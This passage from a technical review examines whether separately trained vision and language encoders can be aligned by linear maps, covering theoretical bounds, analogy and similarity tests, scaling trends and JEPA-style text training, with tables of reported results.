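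When the modalities pair up states differently, they have different matrices, K₁ and K₂. With δ for the gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue of K₂, the root-mean-square distance between matching vectors after the best rotation is at most

(2√(2k) / δ) × ‖K₁ − K₂‖

where ‖K₁ − K₂‖ is the most that the difference matrix can stretch a vector. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual error was never more than 18% of the paper's bound, which also uses a second measure of the difference and takes whichever gives the smaller value.

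The form given here is informative only when the matrices differ by less than half the gap, because two whitened sets of vectors are at most √(2k) apart after the best rotation. By a similar argument, groups of patterns separated from the rest by a large gap should still align despite a mismatch, while those near the end of the list may not align at all. This is consistent with the evidence that broad categories transfer between models better than fine distinctions.

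Another theorem in the paper covers details that belong to one modality, such as the wording of a caption or the viewpoint of a photograph. If ρ is the fraction of an encoder's whitened vectors that the scene explains, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average squared error after the best rotation is at least

2k(1 − ρ)

whatever the other encoder does. For a small text encoder trained by next-token prediction, with k = 32, this minimum was 25.1 and the measured error against DINOv2 was 40.3. Details that the scene did not explain were therefore enough to account for more than half of the error.

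Real models do not meet the main theorem's assumptions, and Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets them exactly. DINOv2 pairs two crops of one photograph, while a language model predicts the next token from the text before it, so the two models do not pair the same states. A caption also omits much of the scene.

The paper's analysis of next-token prediction gives another reason to allow more than a rotation. Even perfect training on this task determines a language model's vectors only up to an invertible matrix at best, and such a matrix can stretch directions as well as rotate them. Two perfectly trained models could therefore have different distances between the same texts, and a linear map could still translate each model's vectors into the other's.

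### The argument that no exact map exists

Gideoni and colleagues conclude the opposite, that current vision and language representations cannot be aligned by a linear map. They expect this to remain true for larger models because they attribute it to the data. Their argument uses relations between concepts, starting with analogies. For example, the analogy "king is to queen as man is to woman" holds exactly in a model if the difference between its vectors for "king" and "queen" equals the difference between its vectors for "man" and "woman".

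They first prove that shared analogies are not enough for a linear map. Their counterexample has four concepts with these vectors:

| Concept | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | (1, 1) |
| B | 2 | (2, 1) |
| C | 3 | (3, 2) |
| D | 4 | (4, 2) |

A is to B as C is to D in both models. In the first model, D is four times A, so any matrix must map D to four times wherever it maps A. But in the second model, four times A is (4, 4), while D is (4, 2), so no matrix can map the first model to the second. The second model has an extra number, which can't be detected from the analogy because it is the same for A and B and the same for C and D. A matrix can map the second model to the first by copying the first number and dropping the second.

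Gideoni and colleagues then apply their two conditions for an exact map. Identical tables of dot products, which they call the same similarity structure, guarantee a map that preserves distances. Any exact linear map requires the target to keep every linear relation among the source vectors, such as "zebra equals horse plus stripes", which they call a generalised analogy. These include ordinary analogies, so a single analogy that holds exactly in the source but not in the target rules out an exact linear map.

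A test of the similarity condition used photographs and captions from COCO, with DINOv3 encoding the pictures and a small sentence encoder encoding the text. Two city scenes had a cosine similarity of 0.96 as pictures but only 0.44 as captions, because one caption mentions red double-decker buses and the other an old building with a spire. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, while their captions had a similarity of 0.97. Picture and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 in about 2% of comparisons. A few of these cases seem to be encoder mistakes.

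The analogy dataset, VisLingA, combines a standard set of word analogies with about five to ten pictures of each concept from Wikimedia Commons. It has 15,455 analogies between 746 concepts. A model succeeds on "A is to B as C is to D" if D is among the ten concepts nearest to B − A + C. Every text model succeeded more than 75% of the time, and every vision model less than 45%. Guessing would succeed about 1.3% of the time.

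### What the failed analogies can rule out

Gideoni and colleagues conclude from this that the condition on generalised analogies cannot hold, and therefore no linear map preserves the concepts. This does not follow from the test, because the theorem is about relations that hold exactly, while the test counts an analogy as present if the right concept is among the ten nearest. Vectors averaged from real photographs will almost never satisfy an analogy exactly.

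If each vector has 768 or more numbers, the 746 concept vectors can be linearly independent. When they are, a matrix can map them exactly to any targets, even if the pairs are shuffled. If an encoder's vectors have fewer than 746 numbers, some must be linear combinations of others, so a matrix cannot fit every set of targets. Where an exact map exists, the only open question is how well it works on new concepts.

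The analogy data can still help predict how well a linear map will do on new items. The remainder A − B − C + D would be zero if the analogy were exact. A linear map has to send the source's remainder to the target's. If the remainder has a length of 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target, the map must stretch that direction tenfold. It will also stretch any noise in that direction tenfold, so it is likely to do badly on new items.

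This problem mainly affects maps from text to vision, because the analogies hold better in text. A map from vision to text has to turn a large remainder into a small one, which it can do by shrinking vectors along the remainder's direction. The vision models' low accuracy is therefore weak evidence against mapping from vision to text, as LiMBeR and most connected systems do.

The pictures may also partly explain the low accuracy. The concepts include countries, cities and currencies, as well as words such as "unreasonable" and "smartest" that have no obvious representative photograph. In a random sample shown in the paper, all five pictures for Oman come from the Chief of the National Guard Bureau, and four of the five for Wichita come from one photographer. Their average may reflect a particular event or a photographer's interests more than the place. Gideoni and colleagues attribute the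 low accuracy to the difficulty of depicting abstract concepts and certain nouns, such as countries. That supports their view that the data differ, but it provides little evidence about concepts that a photograph can show.

Their experiment with removed concepts, in which connected systems rarely recognised zebras without zebra pairs, is better evidence because it tests generalisation directly.

### What the cosine differences measure

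Gideoni and colleagues also measured how much two models' cosine similarities differ on COCO, using the root mean square difference over pairs of items. The table gives the results relative to the difference between two text models, which was 0.05.

| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two sizes of one text model | 1.0 |
| Two sizes of DINOv3 | 1.3 |
| DINOv3 and a text model | 3.3 |
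| DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| A text model and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |
| CLIP's image encoder and its text encoder | 2.9 |

The difference between vision and text is about three times as large as the differences within each modality, but the within-modality comparisons are between two sizes of the same model, which should agree unusually well. DINOv3 also differs far more from CLIP's image encoder, another vision model, than from a text model. If the measure only reflected what photographs and captions contain, two vision models given the same photographs would not differ so much.

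A constant offset can produce such a result. If one model's vectors are (1, 0) for dog and (0, 1) for truck, their cosine similarity is 0. If another model has the same two numbers plus a third that is 2 for every item, its vectors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and their similarity is 0.8. The two models arrange the items in the same way, and a matrix can remove the third number. An overall difference in how widely the similarities are spread would also affect the measure. If both of CLIP's encoders have a large offset, that would also explain why they differ so much from the other models but by only 2.9 from each other.

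CLIP has a related offset, called the modality gap. Although the model is trained on images and captions together, its image vectors as a group lie in a different region from its text vectors. The cause is disputed. Gideoni and colleagues report that Liang and colleagues, who described the gap in 2022, attributed it to how such models are initialised and optimised, while Schrodi and colleagues argued in 2025 that it comes from unequal information in images and captions.

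The modality gap is no obstacle to a linear map with an added constant, because the constant can move the average picture onto the average caption. The gap also doesn't directly affect the cosine measure, which only compares pictures with pictures and captions with captions. That measure depends instead on how far each group lies from the origin.

A fairer test would subtract each model's average vector and correct for overall scale before comparing the similarities, as CKA does. In an appendix, Gideoni and colleagues show that if both tables of dot products are centred and scaled to length one, the squared difference between them is exactly 2(1 − CKA). Even then, a difference rules out only maps that preserve distances up to a common scale.

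The cosine data therefore do not show that vision and language can't be aligned by a linear map. The two theories are compatible, since Balestriero and LeCun's theorem assumes that every modality captures the full state of the world, and Gideoni and colleagues argue that pictures and captions don't. Both theories imply that real models will align imperfectly, but neither predicts how large the misalignment will be.

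### Varying what the two inputs share

Tjandrasuwita, Ekbote and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment*, tried to separate the effects of missing information from those of differences in form. They generated artificial data in which each item had some features that both modalities shared and some that were unique to one. A neural network then scrambled the second modality without losing any information, and the more layers it had, the more the two modalities differed in form. They trained a separate encoder on each modality to predict a label, then compared the two encoders' vectors with CKA.

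When the label depended mostly on shared features, alignment was highest if the second encoder had more layers than the network that scrambled its input. A deep enough encoder can therefore undo a non-linear difference in form before anyone fits a map. When the label depended more on unique features, extra layers no longer helped reliably, and the maximum alignment across encoders fell.

Tjandrasuwita and colleagues conclude that the data impose an upper limit on alignment. But the inputs contained the same shared features throughout, and only the label changed. Training does little to make an encoder represent a shared feature that doesn't help predict the label. The fall in alignment may therefore come from what the encoders learned to represent rather than from what the inputs had in common. The experiment does show that unique information can limit alignment, but it points to a larger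 role for training than the conclusion suggests.

They then tested DINOv2 and separately trained language models on the Wikipedia image-caption pairs that Huh and colleagues had used. To reduce the information each image shared with its caption, they deleted a percentage of the caption's characters and replaced the same percentage of the image's pixels with random noise. The highest nearest-neighbour score fell as these percentages increased.

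Damaging the text removes shared information but also gives the models inputs unlike anything in their training. At 25% and 45% damage, smaller BLOOM models had better language-modelling scores than all the others, which suggests that the broken text disrupted the models unequally. Huh and colleagues, and later Herbst and colleagues, avoided this problem by shortening detailed descriptions into normal sentences. Alignment fell in both studies, which is more convincing evidence that missing information lowers it.

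Better alignment is not always useful. Tjandrasuwita and colleagues trained models on several tasks and measured how strongly performance correlated with alignment across modalities. The correlations were 0.94 and 0.97 for recognising digits from pictures and speech recordings, where both inputs contain the answer. For four tasks on emotion, sentiment, humour and sarcasm in video, the correlations between vision and text ranged from −0.35 to 0.53. Similarly, *To Align or Not to Align* (2025) reports consistent gains from training encoders to agree when the modalities shared most of the useful information. A model that discards everything the other model lacks may align better but lose details that a task needs.

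### Linear and non-linear maps between the same encoders

The most direct way to look for non-linearity is to keep two encoders frozen and change only the map, as Balestriero and LeCun did in a captioning system. Its language model learned from text alone to reconstruct a caption from its vector. To describe a photograph, the system mapped vectors from DINOv2 and DINOv3 into the space of caption vectors and gave the result to the language model.

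The researchers fitted a rotation, an unrestricted matrix and a two-layer neural network on the same 30,000 Flickr pairs. The rotation was strictly a matrix with perpendicular rows of length one, because the two sides had different numbers of dimensions. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how well captions match human ones (scores below are multiplied by 100). The last two columns show scores for a second method, which samples several captions and picks the one that agrees best with the others.

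| Map | Flickr | COCO | Flickr, consensus | COCO, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 50.4 | 80.2 | 53.8 | 83.2 |
| Unrestricted matrix | 53.1 | 63.5 | 56.1 | 65.2 |
| Two-layer network | 49.8 | 58.5 | 51.1 | 59.7 |

The unrestricted matrix did slightly better than the rotation on new Flickr photographs but much worse on COCO, which contributed no pairs to the fit. The non-linear network did worst on both. Balestriero and LeCun take the rotation's success on COCO as a sign that the two spaces agree up to a rotation.

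The rotation cannot shrink or magnify directions within the space it keeps, so it has to give each of them a reasonable size whatever the training data. An unrestricted matrix has to learn those sizes from the training pairs. If Flickr's photographs hardly vary in some direction, the pairs give little evidence about how the matrix should treat it, and errors there will matter on COCO if its photographs vary more. The rotation's advantage does not come from having far fewer parameters. For the best captioner, which has 5,120 numbers per image and 384 per text, the rotation has 1.9 million free parameters and an unrestricted matrix has about 2 million.

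The image encoders learned without text, but an image captioner wrote many of the texts that the text encoder learned from. The text encoder may therefore have learned something about images indirectly, which would have made the mapping easier.

With 30,000 pairs, making the map more flexible is not enough to improve it. The relation between the encoders may still be partly non-linear. A sufficiently large two-layer network can closely approximate any linear map, so with enough pairs and good training it should do at least as well as one. Its lower scores in the table must therefore come from estimation error or imperfect training, which could hide a real non-linear relation.

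Ridge regression can work better than a rotation. It beat Procrustes alignment on Sun and colleagues' chest scans, where the shared directions needed stretching. Their training and test scans were also more similar to each other than Flickr is to COCO, so errors in rarely used directions probably mattered less.

Other comparisons show small or inconsistent gains from non-linear maps. When Gideoni and colleagues included all the concepts in training, detection ranged only from 84.0% to 85.9% across the linear and non-linear captioning adapters, and from 79.0% to 81.5% across the retrieval ones. But recognising five familiar objects is a coarse test that would miss most improvements in detail.

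The clearest gain from a non-linear map comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose gated layer outperformed a linear one trained with the same loss. They used millions of pairs, so estimation error should have hidden less of the benefit. But their ordinary non-linear layer did worse than the linear one, so the gain may depend as much on how easy a particular layer is to train as on the relation between the encoders.

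To separate the causes, researchers could fit linear and non-linear maps between the same frozen encoders, using more and more pairs. If the linear map still had a larger error once extra pairs stopped improving either map, the difference would measure the error caused by non-linearity. Collecting several captions per photograph would help to measure missing information, because the variation among captions of one picture sets a minimum error for any map from the picture.

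## Do stronger models or different training close the gap?

A map between two frozen encoders can only use what the encoders already represent. Better encoders could represent images and text more similarly, as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts. Researchers disagree about whether this is still happening as language models get stronger, and some argue that how a text encoder learns matters more than its size.

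### The original trend

Huh and colleagues measured a language model's ability by how well it predicted four million tokens of web text. They scored this in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Better models need fewer bits, so the researchers plotted 1 minus this number against the mutual nearest-neighbour score on the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. Better language models aligned better with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned better with language models.

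Language models' alignment with DINOv2 rose linearly with their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday situation. With scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the relationship looked more like a sudden jump.

Huh and colleagues explain the trend by arguing that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so models that do many things well should end up with similar ones. A larger model is also more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one.

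### Does the old line predict newer models?

Koepke and colleagues tested the trend on 55 language models, the 19 from the original experiment and 36 others, most of them newer. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a line that predicts alignment from the benchmark score, using only the original 19 models. They then applied the line to the other 36 and computed

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)²

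where aᵢ is the alignment of new model i, âᵢ is the line's prediction and ā is the average alignment of the new models. Perfect predictions give 1. A value of 0 means that the line does no better than guessing the average for every model, and a negative value means that it does worse. At −1.75, the line's squared errors are 2.75 times those of the constant guess.

The table gives averages over four sizes of DINOv2. The last column covers 25 recent models trained only to predict text, with no later training to follow instructions or reason.

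| Benchmark | Original 19 models | 36 newer models | Newer models, text prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| Wikitext (predicting Wikipedia text) | 0.73 | 0.49 | −0.27 |
| ARC (science questions) | 0.70 | −0.58 | −1.34 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.43 | −0.66 | −1.80 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | 0.43 | −1.41 | −3.16 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.34 | −1.75 | −5.11 |

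The old line partly holds for HellaSwag and Wikitext and fails for the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Later training doesn't explain the failure, because the line also fails for models without it. (The lower values in the last column may partly reflect a narrower group of models, since R² falls when there is less variation to predict.)

The failure on ARC is more informative than the failure on GSM8K. A straight line never described GSM8K well, even for the original models, so we shouldn't expect it to work for new ones. The line for ARC fitted the original models almost as well as the line for HellaSwag did, but it still failed for new ones.

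Alignment can still be rising when R² is negative. Suppose the old line predicts 0.15, 0.17 and 0.19 for three new models, and their real scores are 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14. Alignment still rises linearly with ability, but R² is −24 because the new models start lower and improve more slowly than the line predicts.

Koepke and colleagues have other evidence that the rise has levelled off. On the four knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, models stronger than the best of the original 19 did not have higher nearest-neighbour scores. They also repeated the analysis with RSA and CKA, fitting smooth curves rather than straight lines to all 55 models. The curves flattened over the range of the newer models on every benchmark. The RSA result matters more, because CKA had barely tracked ability even among the original models.

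The trend also depends on the size of the gallery. With a million Wikipedia items and ten neighbours, the differences between language models shrank and the trend disappeared. It returned when the researchers used 10,000 neighbours, or 1% of the gallery. Stronger language models therefore agree more with DINOv2 about the broad region a caption belongs to, but not measurably more about its closest neighbours. Scores at this scale are low for every model, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

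This test also kept the vision side fixed. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but these are versions of one model, and the hypothesis is about what happens when both sides improve. Koepke and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

### Clearer captions restore the correlation

Herbst and colleagues suspected that Wikipedia's captions obscured the trend. They measured how well 21 language models, from the older BLOOMZ family to Qwen3, aligned with DINOv3 on three sets of captioned images, and correlated that alignment with the models' MMLU accuracy.

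| Captions | Correlation with MMLU | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and machine-written | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| DOCCI, full length | 0.66 | 0.001 |

On the full DOCCI captions, the correlation with ARC was higher, at 0.73. Correcting for chance left both DOCCI correlations unchanged. GSM8K showed no significant correlation. Herbst and colleagues suggest that MMLU and ARC require knowledge about the world that pictures also reflect, while arithmetic does not.

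They conclude that the trend persists if the captions are clean and informative enough. This is plausible for Wikipedia. The most common repeated captions in Koepke and colleagues' English Wikipedia collection were "coat of arms" and "Town hall", each with over 2,000 copies. Even the best language model can't infer what a particular building looks like from "Town hall", so strong models have little chance to do better than weak ones on such captions.

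The shortened DOCCI captions still contain much more than that. In the example Herbst and colleagues give, the shortest version has 35 words, about a fifth of the original 177, and mentions a teddy bear's hat and bow and the objects around it. The explanation fits CC3M less well, because its captions in this experiment were machine-written descriptions of the pictures but still gave the weakest correlation.

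The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both found at most a moderate relation between ability and alignment on Wikipedia captions, and neither found that newer models that are better at mathematics are also better aligned. Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024 throughout, so they measured the same coarse agreement that Koepke and colleagues found to grow with ability.

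They also measured different things. A correlation over 21 models can be high even if alignment has levelled off, as long as the oldest and weakest models score well below the rest. Alignment can also still be rising when a line fitted to older models fails to predict newer ones. Fitting a line to the older models on DOCCI captions and testing it on the newer ones would show which of these is happening. Even on DOCCI, where the correlation is 0.66, differences in MMLU account for less than half of the variance in alignment (0.66² ≈ 0.44).

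### Training on two descriptions of one scene

Balestriero and LeCun changed how the text encoder learns. Their theorem on JEPAs implies that separately trained encoders should align best when each learns from pairs of observations of the same scene. For text, this means learning to give similar vectors to two captions of one photograph, rather than to two fragments of a single caption, which share its wording as well as its subject.

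They trained small text encoders from scratch on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, each captioned by five people. The encoders never received an image. The table shows how well each encoder agreed with DINOv2 on 1,000 new photographs, and how often a rotation fitted on 1,014 pairs ranked the right caption first.

| How the text encoder learned | Nearest-neighbour score | Right caption first |
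|---|---|---|
| Two captions of one photograph | 0.232 | 24.6% |
| Two fragments of one caption | 0.132 | 13.3% |
| Predicting the next token | 0.122 | 11.8% |
| Predicting the next token in two joined captions | 0.132 | 13.7% |

The model in the last row is a control. It was given two captions of the same photograph one after the other, so it also had the information that they belong together, but this helped little. The JEPA's advantage must therefore come largely from what it was trained to do with the two captions.

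Balestriero and LeCun tuned only the JEPA that used two captions, which could have favoured it. But every variant of it that trained successfully ranked the right caption first at least 18% of the time. The next-token model began to overfit early in training, and stopping it at its best point raised its result only to 13.4%.

### A small encoder against large language models

In a larger test, Balestriero and LeCun trained encoders with 109 million parameters on the texts of 940 million web images. Each image had its alt-text, which is the short description attached to an image on a web page, and two new captions from an image captioner. They compared the encoders with much larger language models on the original Wikipedia benchmark and on 5,000 COCO pairs, scoring each model's agreement with DINOv2.

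| Text model | Wikipedia | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, two texts of one image | 0.184 | 0.161 |
| JEPA, two masked copies of one text | 0.088 | not reported |
| Next-token prediction on the same texts | 0.111 | not reported |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.151 | 0.113 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.154 | 0.108 |
| MPNet sentence encoder | 0.118 | 0.156 |
| CLIP's text encoder (jointly trained) | 0.124 | 0.132 |

The small JEPA aligned better than language models with over 600 times as many parameters. The Wikipedia figure averages three runs and excludes a fourth, which used a different setting for one part of the loss and scored 0.121. Including it lowers the average to 0.168. At least 43 of the 1,024 Wikipedia captions also appeared among the training texts, but removing them changed the scores of the nine text models checked by at most 0.002.

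MPNet, which other researchers trained on a billion pairs of related sentences, gives some support for the idea. It beat both large language models on COCO, but its training data included COCO captions, and it scored lower than both models on Wikipedia.

Balestriero and LeCun also claim that their JEPA needs 42 times fewer training samples than next-token prediction. The JEPA reached 0.109 on the Wikipedia benchmark after 21.6 million samples, and the next-token model reached 0.111 after 900 million. But they did not score the next-token model earlier in training, so it may have reached 0.109 much sooner. Each JEPA sample contains three texts, which reduces the ratio to 14 when counted in tokens. The next-token run also used larger batches, so it made only about five times as many model updates.

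Comparing the two after the same number of samples is more reliable. With 21.6 million samples and a smaller encoder of 33 million parameters, the JEPA scored 0.108 and next-token prediction 0.071.

### Visual information in the training texts

The captioner that generated two of the three texts for each image uses CLIP's jointly trained image encoder, so its captions could indirectly give the JEPA information about how things look. Balestriero and LeCun tested how much this matters by training the 33-million-parameter encoder on different texts.

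| Images | Texts | Training pairs | Wikipedia score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 million | alt-text | copies of one text | 0.055 |
| 2.24 million | alt-text and its paraphrase | different texts | 0.060 |
| 2.24 million | alt-text and two new captions | different texts | 0.107 |
| 50 million | alt-text | copies of one text | 0.056 |
| 50 million | two new captions | copies of one text | 0.092 |
| 50 million | two new captions | different texts | 0.096 |
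| 50 million | alt-text and two new captions | copies of one text | 0.063 |
| 50 million | alt-text and two new captions | different texts | 0.125 |

When paraphrases of the alt-text by a text-only language model replaced the captioner's texts, the score fell from 0.107 to 0.060, barely above the result for copies of the alt-text alone. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their comparisons with large language models therefore depend on the captioner's texts. But this is a demanding test of their method, because a paraphrase adds no new observation of the scene.

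The choice of pairs mattered most when the encoder could match an alt-text with a new caption. With new captions alone, using different texts instead of copies raised the score only from 0.092 to 0.096. A likely reason is that alt-texts often name things while the captioner describes them. If an alt-text gives a phone's name and the caption describes a small blue device with buttons, an encoder that learns to match the two also learns what that phone looks like. Balestriero and LeCun note that Wikipedia's captions read more like alt-texts, so this knowledge should be especially useful on the Wikipedia benchmark.

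On Flickr, where captions describe the visible scene, the choice of pairs mattered even without alt-texts. With different captions instead of copies, the right caption ranked first for 38.6% of photographs, up from 32.5%.

The experiments with human captions on Flickr avoid the captioner, but they still depend on images because someone has to know which captions describe the same photograph. These text encoders are separately trained, because they never learned from matched images and texts, but the images determined which texts they learned to treat as alike. Ordinary language models lack this help. Class labels have a similar influence on a vision encoder that never processes a sentence.

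### Captioning through one rotation

Balestriero and LeCun's captioning system, which is built around a single rotation, uses the same kind of text encoder. Its best version scored 0.838 CIDEr on COCO. Two earlier systems that also trained their caption generators on text alone, CapDec and DeCap, scored 0.918 and 0.912. They relied on CLIP's jointly trained encoders but did not need the Flickr pairs that determine the rotation.

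Stronger image encoders helped, but the gains were limited. Adding DINOv3 to DINOv2 raised the score of an earlier version of the system from 0.765 to 0.806. Replacing that DINOv3 model with a much larger, seven-billion-parameter one raised it only to 0.816.

The caption writer did far better when it received the vector of a real caption instead of one mapped from a picture. The version that scored 0.765 from pictures scored 1.305 from captions. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because a picture doesn't determine a caption's exact wording.

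### Does the gap come from the data or the training?

Gideoni and colleagues expect the misalignment to persist in larger models because photographs and captions contain different information. Balestriero and LeCun instead think the choice of training pairs is the main way to improve alignment. Their results suggest that today's gap doesn't depend on the data alone. Scores on the Wikipedia benchmark ranged from 0.088 to 0.184 depending on the training objective, even though the texts, encoder size and number of samples were the same.

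But the data also matter when the objective stays fixed. Training on copies of the captioner's texts instead of copies of alt-texts raised the score from 0.056 to 0.092. The best score, 0.184, is still far below this benchmark's same-modality ceiling of about 0.5, and the rise from 0.154 closed less than a tenth of the gap to that ceiling.

Another measurement by Balestriero and LeCun suggests that differences in wording explain only part of the remaining gap. For the Flickr encoders, learning from two captions instead of predicting the next token halved the minimum squared error due to caption-specific details, to 12.6, but the actual error against DINOv2 fell only from 40.3 to 33.5. Even the encoder trained on the texts of 940 million images had an error of 30.0, compared with 64 for unrelated vectors.

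Some of the remaining error may come from how vision models learn. DINOv2 learns to match two crops of the same photograph, which share its lighting and viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun used video clips to get more varied views of a scene. When the text encoder learned from different captions of a clip, training the image encoder on different frames instead of crops of one frame raised their nearest-neighbour score from 0.059 to 0.067. They have not tried this at DINOv2's training scale.

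Scale can also make up for a less suitable objective in some tests. Balestriero and LeCun tested their models on COCO using the method of Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, which fits a rotation without any pairs. With their small next-token model, 28.7% of candidates on average lay closer to an item than its true match did. The figure was 1.8% for both their best JEPA and Qwen3-8B, a much larger language model. A JEPA trained on masked copies of single texts reached 2.6%, so information about which texts described the same image made little difference here.

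More training on paired texts does not guarantee steady progress either. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a formula for how retrieval improves with the number of samples and the share of training pairs that combine two texts about the same image. Its errors on 85 new runs were about as large as the variation from changing the random seed. But it overestimated retrieval after much longer training. After 320 million samples, the encoder trained entirely on such pairs ranked the right caption first for 41.8% of photographs, below the predicted 45.5%. By then, training had gone through the same 10.2 million images 31 times, so a lack of new data may explain the shortfall.

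A text encoder can also align better with vision by encoding less information. Training it to match two captions of the same photograph rewards it for keeping what the captions share and discarding what only one mentions. If one person writes "a red Toyota in the rain" and another writes "a car on a wet street", encoding the brand makes the captions' vectors harder to match. An encoder trained this way could have a higher alignment score than a large language model and still be worse at distinguishing a Toyota from a Ford.
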